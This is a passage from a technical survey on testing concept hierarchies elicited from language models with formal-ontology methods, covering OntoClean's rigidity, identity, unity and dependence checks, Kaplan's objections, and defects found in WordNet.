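# Checking concept hierarchies drawn from language models with the tools of formal ontology

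## Concept hierarchies from language models and the defects they can have

A concept hierarchy is a set of classes and the subclass links between them, such as "every bicycle is a vehicle". Engineers use concept hierarchies as the vocabulary for databases, software requirements, and the models machines use to predict the effects of their actions. Writing one by hand takes a lot of expert time, so since at least 2023 researchers have been generating them with large language models. Formal ontology, a field between philosophy and computer science, studies general features of classes, such as whether a thing can stop belonging to a class and still exist. It provides checks that an analyst can run on any hierarchy, whether a person or a language model wrote it. It is still an open question which defects those checks find.

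### Classes, instances and links

Ana's bicycle is an instance, one particular thing, and it belongs to the class Bicycle. Vehicle is a wider class. In the subclass link "every bicycle is a vehicle", Bicycle is the child and Vehicle is the parent. If Folding Bicycle is a child of Bicycle, then every folding bicycle is also a vehicle, so no one needs to state that separately.

*Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (2023) defines a concept hierarchy as a set of concepts with a relation ⊑ ("is a") that is reflexive (C ⊑ C for every C) and transitive (if C ⊑ D and D ⊑ E, then C ⊑ E). Two different concepts C and D can satisfy both C ⊑ D and D ⊑ C, in which case the paper treats them as synonyms.

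A concept hierarchy is useful in practice mainly because its links are transitive, so a rule about one class applies to everything below it. If the building manager bans vehicles from standing in front of the fire exit, the ban covers bicycles, folding bicycles, Ana's bicycle, and any class later added under Vehicle. It also covers classes put there by mistake, so one bad link near the top of a hierarchy can do more harm than a dozen at the bottom.

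A part-whole link differs from a kind-of link. The front wheel is part of Ana's bicycle, but a wheel is not a kind of bicycle, and a rule that every vehicle must carry a registration sticker does not apply to the wheel. The two relations are easy to confuse because they look the same in an indented outline.

### What "necessarily" adds

For "bicycle" to be a subclass of "vehicle", every bicycle must necessarily be a vehicle, that is, however things might have gone. If every bicycle in a courtyard is red this morning, "every bicycle is a red thing" is true of the courtyard, but it is not a subclass link, because Ana could paint hers blue tonight. Philosophers describe necessity using possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could be. In an example from Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, each possible arrangement of blocks on a table is one world.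 The meaning of a class C is then a function that takes a world w and returns C(w), the set of things that belong to the class in that world. C ⊑ D holds when C(w) ⊆ D(w) for every w, so one world with a blue bicycle rules out the link to red things. Using this method doesn't require believing that the other worlds exist. One limitation, which Guarino concedes, is that "triangle" and "trilateral" get the same meaning, since they apply to the same figures in every world.

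### Four things called an ontology

Guarino writes that, in the simplest case, an ontology is a hierarchy of concepts with subsumption (subclass) links. The word has other uses, and the literature switches between them. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, distinguish three. An ontology can be a document, such as a numbered release of ChEBI, a chemistry ontology that anyone can download. It can be the way a person or group conceives of a domain, such as human anatomy according to Galen. Or it can be the categories that some part of reality actually contains, which can differ greatly from how people conceive of them, as Galen's anatomy shows.

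Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, use the word "ontology" in a fourth way. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an agent's ontology is the model of its environment that it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. A programmer may have designed that model, or the agent may have learned it from experience, in which case people may not be able to understand it.

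Köhler and Neuhaus argue that ChatGPT has none of the three they distinguish, and they instead study the categories that its texts presuppose. Their argument rests partly on the disputable claim that such systems produce text without comprehension. They also observe that small changes to a question can produce contradictory answers, which is enough reason not to treat a hierarchy from a language model as a report of some fixed scheme inside it. The hierarchy is a document, and whether it fits what people mean, what exists, and what some machine represents are three further questions.

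### Two ways of eliciting a hierarchy

Elicitation means getting a language model to output classes and links, most directly by asking for them. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* describes a procedure that starts from one seed concept and queries the model for its subconcepts, then for the subconcepts of each of those, and so on. The procedure also prompts the model for a description of every concept and includes a verification step to filter out wrong answers.

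The wording of the seed can greatly change the number of concepts a model produces. *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo from May 2024 in which "coastal ecosystems" produced 5 concepts, while "Coastal ecosystems", with a capital, produced 18 in one run and 20 in another. The Portuguese "ecossistemas costeiros" produced 36. These are only a few runs of an outdated model, so the sizes mean little. But the two runs with identical wording gave similar results, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole spread.

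Classes can also be drawn from a model's answers to questions that don't mention classes. Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT for the difference between a monkey and a hammer and took the categories "living organism" and "inanimate object" from the answer. On a much larger scale, the GPTKB project asks a model for facts about one entity, then about every new entity that appears in the answers, and merges the results afterwards. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, which started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, produced 101 million facts and 4,715 classes in 27 hours for $3,500. The version in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) has 66,000 classes, too many for a person to go through link by link.

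A model can also write a taxonomy that does not match the facts it states. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined an earlier version of GPTKB and found that the taxonomy the model wrote unaided leaned towards science and engineering and did not match the content of the facts it had supplied.

The other way is a generation pipeline, which splits the job into stages and usually starts from documents. Lisena, Plu and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies*, describe one with six:

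1. The model extracts entities and relations from the source text.
2. It writes a definition for each.
3. It assigns data types to attributes such as dates and sums of money.
4. It builds the hierarchy from the top down, under seven fixed categories that include Agent, Process and Quality.
5. It translates everything into OWL, the standard Web Ontology Language, and declares some sibling classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both.
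6. It reviews and tidies the result.

Software validates the output of each stage and sends failures back to the model with an error message. Lisena and colleagues argue that this prevents the flat hierarchies and superfluous elements that come from prompting a model for a whole ontology directly. Using stages creates another weakness if later stages cannot send work back to earlier ones. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (2026) describes a simple baseline pipeline in which the stage that repairs errors cannot trigger a new draft. If the generator leaves out a class for "premium payment" when it processes a contract, the class stays missing in every later stage.

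### Why specifications and world models need one

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification under every possible condition. The requirements usually begin as ordinary prose, which is ambiguous. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) lists missing domain models among the obstacles to formalising them, and proposes a workflow that gives the language model a domain ontology along with the requirements. For example, nobody can prove that a delivery robot keeps vehicles away from a courtyard's fire exit until someone has decided what counts as a vehicle.

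Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea to AI systems in general. In their scheme, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The specification uses the terms of the world model, so the world model has to be detailed enough to express it. Where the surroundings are too complicated for engineers to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can read and audit.

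Readability is much of the appeal. Researchers dispute whether a trained network contains a coherent model of the world, and *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) avoids the dispute by making the world model a readable program, so that anyone can check its coherence directly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for something similar, a symbolic layer that the agent builds as it learns and that a verifier can reason about.

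However, coherence is weaker than correctness. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) notes that structural checks do not guarantee that a generated requirement matches the behaviour its author intended. Its pipeline therefore adds a second language model to judge the meaning, but that model's judgement must then be trusted.

### Five kinds of defect

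A hierarchy can go wrong in at least five ways, and they differ in what somebody would have to know in order to notice.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Data Provider is a child of Company, and the same file declares the two classes disjoint. |
| Meaning clash | A shop's catalogue has the link "every bicycle is a stock item". |
| False link | "Every mobility scooter is a bicycle." |
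| Missing concept | An insurance hierarchy has no class for premium payments. |
| Wrong reference | A goal mentions "carbon atoms", meaning indivisible basic objects, and the world contains none. |

One of the ontologies that Lisena and colleagues generated contains a contradiction. Data Provider can have no instances, because any instance would have to both be a company and not be one. Someone can find this contradiction by querying the file, without knowing anything about data providers.

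The shop's catalogue contains no contradiction, and every bicycle in the shop may well be in stock. But a bicycle stops being a stock item when a customer buys it, while remaining a bicycle, so the link from "bicycle" to "stock item" cannot be a necessary one. OntoClean, a method developed by Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty, targets clashes like this. An analyst labels each class, and the method rules out certain combinations of labels between child and parent.

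The scooter link would remain after that treatment, because mobility scooters and bicycles are both lasting kinds of vehicle and the two classes don't conflict at that level of generality. But the link is false, and if the manager bans bicycles from the lift, it extends the ban to the scooter of a resident who cannot use the stairs. Whether a false link also produces a contradiction depends on what else the file contains. If the file also states that every bicycle has pedals and that no mobility scooter does, the link contradicts those statements, and software can detect the error.

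Language models often omit concepts and the links between them. *CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark, gives models the questions that a finished ontology should be able to answer and compares their output with a reference ontology. Models recovered 71.5% of the reference terms, and only 56.1% of the terms they proposed were in the reference. On two of the benchmark's ontologies, the models' output contained on average fewer than one subclass relation, direct or by chaining, while the references had 12 and 8. A missing link does the same sort of damage as a missing concept. Lisena and colleagues found a Resale Policy class with no link to Policy, so a rule about all policies would not apply to it.

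The carbon example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification*, and its fault lies outside the hierarchy. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, which their machine represents as basic objects. Every link in the hierarchy may be correct, but the world turns out to be made of something else, so the machine's goal no longer refers to the diamond in jewellery. Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal refer to the right things despite this mismatch.

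Formal checks may not find all five defects. Guarino notes that a set of axioms only approximates the meaning its author intended and generally allows some unintended readings. A hierarchy can therefore pass every logical test and still describe something other than what its author had in mind.

Checks can also reject correct material. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) used ontologies to check the database queries that AI agents write, and they illustrate the possible outcomes with a small invented vocabulary. A query for Dublin's birth date correctly fails the check, because only people have birth dates and no city is a person. A correct query for Dublin's population also fails, because the vocabulary lacks the term "population". A query meant to find who founded Dublin passes even though it returns the people born there, because every type fits.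 In their main test, on the protein database UniProt, they checked real agent answers against the database's own expert-written ontology, and the resulting flags were only marginally more precise than random ones. The number of defects a check finds is therefore of little use without the number of sound links it rejects.

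## Guarino and Welty's taxonomy: how the OntoClean checks work

OntoClean turns objections like the one to "every bicycle is a stock item" into a routine procedure. The analyst gives classes labels, called tags, that record four meta-properties: rigidity, identity, unity and dependence. Meta-properties are properties of a class rather than of its instances. *Ontological Analysis of Taxonomic Relationships* (Guarino and Welty, 2000) defines the tags in logic and applies them to a messy hierarchy of 22 classes, most of it copied from ontologies already in use. Their 2004 chapter, *An Overview of OntoClean*, goes through the same hierarchy class by class with much less logic.

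Experienced modellers usually see how a hierarchy should look but can't justify it to others. OntoClean is meant to give them arguments. Alan Rector, who builds medical ontologies, told Guarino and Welty that it had cut the time spent arguing with doctors.

### Rigidity

Person is the standard example of a rigid class (+R). Ana could lose her job or her hair, but she couldn't stop being a person and still exist. Student is anti-rigid (~R), because every student could exist without being a student. Some classes are essential to some of their instances and optional for others. The overview's example is having a brain in the world of *The Wizard of Oz*, where humans must have one but the Scarecrow need not. The tag −R, for non-rigid, covers both these mixed classes and the anti-rigid ones.

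In the formulas, φ(x) means that x is an instance of the class φ, and □ means "in every possible world". The other symbols are the usual ones for "every" (∀), "some" (∃), "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

| Tag | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| +R | ∀x (φ(x) → □φ(x)) | Every instance is necessarily an instance. |
| −R | ∃x (φ(x) ∧ ¬□φ(x)) | At least one instance might not have been one. |
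| ~R | ∀x (φ(x) → ¬□φ(x)) | Every instance might not have been one. |

These definitions depend on what could happen, not just on what does. Someone who spends an entire life in hospital never stops being a hospital patient. Welty and Andersen (2005) point out in *Towards OntoClean 2.0* that Hospital Patient is still anti-rigid, because that person could have gone home. A definition that mentioned only change over time would give the wrong tag.

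Children don't inherit rigidity. Every student is a person and Person is rigid, but Student is not.

### Identity

"Is that a dog?" is a question about membership, and "Is that my dog?" is a question about identity. An identity criterion helps to answer the second. Criteria that are both necessary and sufficient are hard to find, especially for natural kinds and artefacts, so Guarino and Welty accept either half. Take any x that exists and belongs to φ at time t, and any y that exists and belongs to φ at time t′. A formula Γ is a necessary identity criterion for φ if, for every such pair,

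x = y → Γ(x,y,t,t′)

and a sufficient one if Γ and "x = y" change places. For people, Γ might be "x at t has the same fingerprints as y at t′".

A class that carries an identity criterion is tagged +I, and one that carries none is tagged −I. A +I class may inherit its criterion from a parent, while +O marks a class that supplies its own. Student inherits its criterion, because a registration number identifies someone only within one school and can't identify the same person across two. Red, the class of red things, is −I because colour determines whether something belongs to the class but doesn't distinguish one red thing from another.

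The overview gives an example from practice in which somebody proposed making Time Interval a subclass of Time Duration. Durations of equal length are the same duration, so there is only one duration of one hour. If intervals were durations, the interval from one to two o'clock next Tuesday would therefore be the same thing as the interval from two to three next Wednesday. But they are different intervals because they occur at different times, so the subclass link is wrong. People who call an interval a duration mean that every interval *has* a duration.

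Both of these classes are tagged +I, so comparing the tags would not reveal the problem. The analyst has to write down the identity criterion for each class and compare the two.

Giving a full identity criterion can be very hard, so Guarino and Welty let modelers compare essential properties instead. A clay statue can't survive losing its shape, but the clay can. The statue and the clay are therefore two things, even if nobody can give a full criterion for either.

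### Unity

Unity concerns a different question about the dog: is the collar part of it? An object x is a whole under a relation ω if ω links all the parts of x to one another and to nothing else. With P(y,x) for "y is part of x", the condition is

P(y,x) → (P(z,x) ↔ ω(z,y)), for all y and z.

In other words, start from any part y, and the things that ω links to y are exactly the parts of x. For a lump of coal, ω is physical connection. For a hammer it also involves a purpose, and for a constellation it is a spatial arrangement. (Formal theories of parts supply the axioms for P itself.)

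A class is +U if a single relation ω makes each of its instances a whole, and −U if no single relation does. Legal Agent is −U because it includes both people and companies, which are wholes in different ways. A class is ~U (anti-unity) if none of its instances is a whole.

Amounts of water are ~U, because a litre of water remains the same litre when it is divided among ten buckets. The Atlantic Ocean is recognisably a single thing. Its edges are vague, but some water definitely belongs to a different ocean. So "every ocean is an amount of water" would make the Atlantic both a whole and not a whole. Oceans consist of water, which is a different relation from being an amount of water.

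### Dependence

A class φ is dependent (+D) if its instances require an instance of some other class ψ to exist, and that other thing is neither a part of them nor what they are made of:

∀x □(φ(x) → ∃y (ψ(y) ∧ ¬P(y,x) ∧ ¬C(y,x)))

Here C(y,x) means that y is a constituent of x. Parent depends on Child, since nobody is a parent without a child. Person does not depend on Heart, because the heart is part of the person. Classes that do not satisfy the formula get −D. Guarino and Welty concede that a rigorous version needs more exclusions. For example, if the universe exists necessarily, the formula makes everything depend on it.

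In his slides *OntoClean and Ontology-driven conceptual modelling*, Guarino adds a ~D tag for classes with no dependence at all. The 2004 overview leaves dependence to intuition.

### The constraints on subclass links

The 2000 paper forbids five combinations of tags.

| Parent | Child | A link this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| ~R | +R | Every human is a student. |
| +I | −I | Every red thing is an apple. |
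| +U | −U | Every legal agent is a person. |
| ~U | +U | Every ocean is an amount of water. |
| +D | −D | Every person is a parent. |

A sixth rule makes two classes disjoint if their identity or unity criteria are incompatible, which rules out the time interval case. The rules also have finer versions. If a parent's instances can't change their parts, neither can its children's instances. If a parent's instances are wholes by physical connection, shape or function, its children's instances must be wholes in the same way. Every class below a countable class must also be countable.

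The overview reduces the list to four constraints and words them differently. If the parent is anti-rigid, the child must be too, and the same applies to anti-unity. If the parent carries an identity criterion, the child must carry the *same* criterion, and likewise for unity. The overview has no constraint on dependence. Its new wording on rigidity is stricter because it also bars mixed classes from falling under an anti-rigid parent.

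Both versions add two assumptions about identity. Everything must belong to some class that carries an identity criterion. If a thing belongs to several classes, perhaps at different times, some class must cover it throughout and carry an identity criterion for it.

The rigidity constraint has a short proof. Suppose that φ is anti-rigid, ψ is rigid, and every ψ is necessarily a φ. Let a be an instance of ψ.

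1. Because ψ is rigid, a is a ψ in every world.
2. Because the link holds in every world, a is a φ in every world.
3. Because a is a φ and φ is anti-rigid, there is a world in which a is not a φ.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. If all humans were necessarily students, no human could leave school, but every student can.

The proof depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. Step 2 requires the subclass link to hold in every world, not just the actual one, and the subclass must have an instance *a*. Square Circle counts as rigid because the formula constrains only instances, and it has none. It is also a subclass of Student, yet no contradiction follows. The argument needs only one instance that belongs to the subclass necessarily, which is why the stricter wording about mixed classes is right.

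### Tagging the 22 classes

The table gives the tags from the overview, with dependence filled in from Guarino's slides.

| Classes | Tags | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | +R −I −U −D | Everything is an entity. |
| Amount of Matter, Location, Group | +R +O ~U −D | Each is just the sum of its parts or members. |
| Group of People | +R +I ~U −D | It inherits its criterion from Group. |
| Physical Object, Living Being, Animal, Person, Organization, Fruit, Apple | +R +O +U −D | These are lasting kinds of whole. |
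| Vertebrate | +R +I +U −D | A backbone is a test of membership and adds nothing on identity. |
| Social Entity | +R −I +U −D | No criterion seems common to all of them. |
| Caterpillar, Butterfly, Red Apple | ~R +I +U −D | Caterpillars turn into butterflies, and no apple has to be red. |
| Country | ~R +O +U −D | Prussia still exists but is no longer a country. |
| Food | ~R +I ~U +D | Food is an amount of matter in an eating event. |
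| Legal Agent | ~R +O −U +D | The law recognises it and gives it an ID number. |
| Agent | ~R −I −U +D | Almost anything can cause something. |
| Red | −R −I −U −D | Some red things may be necessarily red, but most are not. |

The +O tag on Country and Legal Agent breaks a rule in the 2000 paper, which reserves +O for rigid classes. The slides use +L instead, for a criterion that is only local.

Several of these tags reflect choices that other people would make differently. For example, Living Being is tagged as rigid, which implies that a living being no longer exists once it dies.

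### The links that go

Guarino and Welty check the rigid classes first. They call these the backbone, since every individual belongs to at least one of them, and they add the other classes afterwards. These are the links they remove:

| Child and parent | Clash | What is true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Living Being, Amount of Matter | +U under ~U | Living beings consist of matter. |
| Physical Object, Amount of Matter | +U under ~U | Physical objects consist of matter. |
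| Social Entity, Group of People | +U under ~U | Social entities consist of people. |
| Animal, Physical Object | No clash of tags | Animals have physical bodies. |
| Animal and Social Entity, Agent | +R under ~R | Animals and social entities can be agents. |
| Person, Organization and Country, Legal Agent | +R under ~R | People, organisations and countries can be legal agents. |
| Apple, Food | +R under ~R, +U under ~U | Apples can be food. |
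| Caterpillar, Food | +U under ~U | Caterpillars can be food. |

The mistakes in the first four rows come from confusing what a thing is with what it is made of. After cutting your fingernails, you are the same person but are made of a different amount of matter. Modellers have long confused the two. According to the slides, one of two well-known ontologies, WordNet and Pangloss, made Physical Object the parent of Amount of Matter, and the other did the reverse.

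A bridge club and a poker club can have exactly the same members. Groups with the same members are the same group, so if clubs were groups, these two would be one club. A club can also replace its members and remain the same club. In explaining this, Guarino and Welty write that Group and Social Entity both supply identity criteria, although they had tagged Social Entity −I, which means it has none. Social Entity can't be a subclass of Group with either tag. If it has identity criteria, they conflict with those of Group, and if it is −I, it can't go under a +I class.

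Animal and Physical Object, by contrast, have compatible tags. The software that accompanied the 2000 paper caught this case by also asking whether something that stops being an animal stops being a physical object. The modeller answers no, because the body remains after death. Animals must therefore be alive and physical objects need not be, so an animal and its body must be two things. This argument depends entirely on the decision that an animal ceases to exist when it dies.

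The links to Agent and Legal Agent express what a modeller would call a type restriction. Whoever wrote "every animal is an agent" probably meant that animals are among the things that *can* be agents. The overview recommends replacing the links with the statement that every agent is either an animal or a social entity. That statement can't be right by the overview's own account of the tag, which lists the wind and a bomb as agents.

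Removing a link is not enough to fix Country, because the original class mixed two meanings. Prussia, for example, no longer exists as a state but still exists as a region. Guarino and Welty therefore split the class into Country, a political entity, and Geographical Region, which takes its identity criterion from Location. Both are rigid. The split creates a new violation, because Country was previously anti-rigid and, now that it is rigid, can no longer stay under Legal Agent, which is anti-rigid.

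The original hierarchy is missing a class above Caterpillar and Butterfly. The same insect is first a caterpillar and then a butterfly, so by the second assumption about identity, some class must apply to it throughout its life. The repaired hierarchy adds the rigid class Lepidopteran as the parent of both classes.

In the repaired version, Person is still under Vertebrate, which is under Animal, which is under Living Being. Living Being, Physical Object and Amount of Matter are now separate branches under Entity. Far fewer classes have more than one parent. Red is still a class, though Guarino and Welty would rather record colour as an attribute of each thing.

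### Consequences, not verdicts

The checks test whether a hierarchy is consistent with its tags, not whether the tags are right. At the end of the 2000 paper, Guarino and Welty say that "Person is-a Legal-Agent" is inconsistent if Legal Agent is anti-rigid and Person is rigid, but they deny that they are calling it wrong. The overview describes the method as a way to explore the logical consequences of choices, and the slides leave the choice of tags to the modeller.

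If a modeller thinks the law recognises every person for as long as that person exists, they might tag Legal Agent +R to keep Person under it. This removes the rigidity clash. But Legal Agent is +D and Person is −D, so the link still violates the 2000 list unless one of those tags changes too. The identity criterion for legal agents must also hold for people, so nobody can exist without a legal ID or exchange one for another. The modeller can accept all of this, but anyone who disagrees can now dispute three specific claims, about rigidity, dependence and identity.

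This neutrality is useful in an argument, but it limits the method as a test. Whether a hierarchy passes depends on the tags, and experts disagree about them. A wrong tag can lead the method to reject a correct link or accept an incorrect one.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis* (2001), Kaplan accepts the intuitions behind the method but criticizes its formulas, starting with the rigidity constraint. The 2000 paper defined "φ subsumes ψ" as ∀x (ψ(x) → φ(x)), with no □, and claimed that the constraint followed directly from the definitions. Kaplan's counterexample has two worlds and one individual, i. The class names here are added for illustration.

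| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student (φ) | i | nobody |
| Human (ψ) | i | i |

Human is rigid, since i is human in both worlds. Student is anti-rigid, since i is not a student in world 2. Every human in the actual world happens to be a student, so Student subsumes Human by the 2000 definition. Kaplan shows that the counterexample still works with a second individual who belongs to neither class, so it doesn't depend on the classes covering everything.

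Requiring □∀x (ψ(x) → φ(x)) repairs the theorem. The theorem also needs the condition that ψ has an instance, because of cases like Square Circle, but Kaplan's corrected version omits it.

The objection to the identity tags is more damaging. The relation "x = y" satisfies the definition of an identity criterion for every class whatsoever, and it is useless. Guarino and Welty had noticed the problem of trivial criteria, and in a companion paper they added conditions that exclude this one and a few others. Kaplan gets around them with

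x = y ∧ x ≠ c

where c is any object you like, say the Eiffel Tower. If x and y are the same thing and x is not the Eiffel Tower, then x and y are the same thing, so the criterion is sufficient. It differs from "x = y", because it fails for the Eiffel Tower itself. And it holds of something, as long as the world contains anything else. So every class with two or more instances carries it, including Red. Almost nothing is −I, and a constraint that separates +I from −I has almost nothing to do.

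Adding another exclusion wouldn't help, because there are infinitely many such formulas. Kaplan argues that no logical feature separates the useful criteria from the useless ones. "Lumps of clay are the same if they have the same parts" is informative because it replaces one question with another that we may find easier to answer.

The unity tags have a similar problem. Suppose one committee consists of Ana and Ben, and another of Ana and Dana. A relation ω that unifies committees must link Ana to Ben, because they make up the first committee. But Ana is also on the second committee, so everyone ω links to her must be on it, and Ben is not. Kaplan proves that a class carries a unity criterion only if no two of its instances partly overlap. Committees are therefore not +U, even though they are countable and Guarino and Welty had required countable classes to have unity. If members are parts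 of a club, Guarino and Welty's +U tag for Social Entity is wrong for the same reason.

No class with any instances can satisfy the definition of anti-unity (~U). For any object a, let ω be the relation "both are parts of a". This relation links the parts of a to one another and to nothing else, so a is a whole, whether it is a litre of water or an ocean. In the slides, Guarino tries an extra condition that excludes the relation "both are parts of some common thing", but it still allows Kaplan's relation, which names the particular object a.

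Kaplan also finds that the 2000 paper switches between possible worlds and times. Its formula for rigidity is about worlds, but the question in its software is whether something "ceases" to be an animal, which is about time.

### What survives

Kaplan replaces the faulty constraints with a rule that compares particular criteria. If φ carries the identity criterion Γ and ψ does not, then φ can't be a parent of ψ. This gives sensible results where the word "incompatible" did not. For example, "same two edges and same angle between them" identifies triangles but not polygons in general, so Triangle can't be the parent of Polygon, but the rule allows Polygon to be the parent of Triangle. The same rule works for unity.

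In their 2004 overview, Guarino and Welty adopt the two main repairs, though they don't mention Kaplan. They now define subsumption over every possible state of affairs and require the child to carry the same criterion as the parent. They keep the +I, −I and ~U tags and explain them in words.

Most of the cleaned hierarchy doesn't need those tags. Amounts of matter, groups and food all have the criterion "same parts" (or "same members"), while living beings, clubs and caterpillars can change parts and stay the same. Comparing these criteria therefore removes the same links that anti-unity removed. The drawback is that the analyst has to work out the criterion for each kind of thing instead of looking up a pair of labels in a table.

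Welty and Andersen collect a series of further corrections to the definition of rigidity. In these formulas ◇ means "in at least one possible world", φ(x,t) means that x belongs to φ at time t, and E(x,t) means that x exists at t.

| Version | Formula | What it requires of Aristotle, if he is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ∀x (φ(x) → □φ(x)) | He is a person in every world. |
| Basic, from Kaplan | ∀x (◇φ(x) → □φ(x)) | The same, even if he is a person only in some other world. |
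| Temporal | □∀x,t (φ(x,t) → □∀t′ φ(x,t′)) | He is a person at all times in every world. |
| Temporal with existence | □∀x,t (φ(x,t) → □∀t′ (E(x,t′) → φ(x,t′))) | He is a person whenever he exists. |

The last version deals with worlds where Aristotle's parents never met, in which it would be odd to insist that he is a person. *Identity and Modality in OntoClean* (Carrara, Giaretta and colleagues, 2004) gives a close variant that applies only to things that exist when they belong to the class.

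Welty and Andersen treat the formulas as definitions of different kinds of rigidity instead of choosing one. They add others, such as one for classes that things join and never leave, like Dead Person. They also adopt the condition missing from the proof, that every class must be able to have an instance. They keep several versions for a practical reason. A library catalogue has to count Aristotle as a person now, while many people would say that persons exist only while they are alive. Two ontologies can therefore both contain a rigid class called Person but differ on whether it includes the dead. Welty and Andersen admit that there is little experience of using the distinctions on real ontologies.

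Others have used rigidity without the rest of the OntoClean checks. Seyed and Shapiro's *Applying Rigidity to Standardizing OBO Foundry Candidate Ontologies* combines it with the theory of types in a widely used upper ontology. They did this because the OBO Foundry, which coordinates biomedical ontologies, had no formal criteria for accepting new ones.

### An ontology from 2026

Hernández, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, used the four meta-properties while designing their classes, before there was anything to clean. Interatomic potentials are models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them, and machine-learned ones do this far more cheaply than quantum-mechanical calculations. The ontology describes the methods, their training data and their published test results. Its 36 classes fall into these categories:

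| Category | Tags | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sortal | +R +I +U −D | 25 | Trained Model |
| Subordinate sortal | +R +I +U +D | 5 | Implementation |
| Role | ~R −I −U +D | 0 | (none yet) |
| Reified relation | ~R −I −U +D | 3 | Benchmark Result |
| Under discussion | to change | 3 | DFT Settings |

The constraints had very little to check, because only seven subclass links connect two of the ontology's own classes. In all seven, the parent and child are in the same category, so their tags can't clash. The analysis had more effect on the other axioms. For instance, the ontology requires every hyperparameter setting to belong to a training run, because a setting depends on one.

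The classes that fitted badly were the reified relations, which treat a relation among several things as a thing itself. For example, "The cutoff radius was 5 ångströms in this run" becomes an instance of Hyperparameter Setting that connects a run, a hyperparameter and a value. Hernández and colleagues found that the closest category in OntoClean was Role, whose usual example is Student. They thought using it would obscure what the class was for, so they created a new category. It has the same tags as Role, so the four meta-properties don't distinguish the two.

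Those tags are also doubtful. By Guarino and Welty's definition, ~R means that each setting could have existed without being a setting, and it is hard to say what else it could have been. The −I tag is just as hard to defend, because "same run, same hyperparameter, same value" looks like a good identity criterion.

These classes record the settings of the quantum-mechanical calculations, mostly density functional theory (DFT), that produce training data. Suppose two calculations use the same functional, energy cutoff and grid. Either each has its own setting and the two match, or they share one setting. Similarly, two one-hour meetings occupy two intervals but have one duration. The current release gives each calculation its own setting. Hernández and colleagues plan to switch to shared templates once they have removed the duplicates from their data on 20 published studies, and the switch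 will change all four tags.

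## WordNet and Wikidata: defects found in large hierarchies made by people

A hierarchy of 22 classes can show how the OntoClean checks work, but not how often real hierarchies fail them. Researchers have searched WordNet and Wikidata, which are far larger, for the kinds of mistake that formal ontology describes.

### How WordNet orders its nouns

WordNet is an electronic dictionary of English that a team at Princeton began developing in 1985. Its entries are synsets, sets of words that share one meaning, such as "life form, organism, being, living thing". A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. The main link between nouns is hyponymy, the "is a kind of" relation. For example, Horse is a hyponym of Equine. The team organised WordNet as a network partly because this fitted the evidence on how speakers organise words in their minds. They sorted the nouns into 25 classes and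 later merged these into nine top concepts: Abstraction, Act, Entity, Event, Group, Phenomenon, Possession, Psychological Feature and State.

The Princeton team built WordNet as a dictionary, but others began to use it as an ontology and read each hyponym link as a subclass link. Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies*, tested that reading. They loaded the 66,027 noun synsets of version 1.6 into a reasoning system as classes, turned hyponymy into subclass links, and applied an early form of OntoClean to the top levels. They concede that this translation is wrong in places, so a link that fails the test may still be correct as a dictionary entry.

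### Palestine, germicides and prey

WordNet 1.6 listed Trust Territory, a kind of country, under Territorial Dominion alongside Macao and Palestine, which are particular places. It also listed the Fall of Adam and Eve, a particular event, alongside Miracle, a kind of event, under Event. Trust Territory is a proper subclass because every trust territory is a territorial dominion. Palestine is a single place with no instances, so "every Palestine is a territorial dominion" makes no sense. A query for the kinds of dominion would still return Macao. WordNet 1.6 had no "instance of" relation, so its editors had no other way to attach a place to its class. The four meta-properties don't help here, because an analyst has to know that something is a class before tagging it.

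WordNet places Person under Causal Agent, a link that rigidity tags can test. Gangemi and colleagues treat Causal Agent as a role, which makes it anti-rigid, so it can't be the parent of the rigid class Person. Tagging Causal Agent as rigid (+R), on the grounds that the capacity to act is essential to people, would be a mistake because WordNet also puts Germicide, Vasoconstrictor and Antifungal under it. A litre of alcohol can kill germs, but it has no intentions, and it would be the same alcohol if it never touched a germ. Comparing tags would not expose this mistake, because a rigid parent may have anti-rigid children. Gangemi and colleagues conclude that an analyst should look at all of a class's children before choosing its tags.

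They also noticed that classes at the same level can differ greatly in generality. Animal has the children Chordate and Larva, but also Work Animal, Captive and Prey, which seem too specific for that position. They explain the difference by classing Chordate as a type, a rigid class that supplies its own identity criterion, and Prey as a role, which an animal can take on and lose. Roles are allowed under types, so the mixture is untidy but breaks no rule. Gangemi and colleagues count Larva among the types, which is hard to reconcile with Guarino and Welty's anti-rigid tag for Caterpillar.

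### The repaired top level and DOLCE

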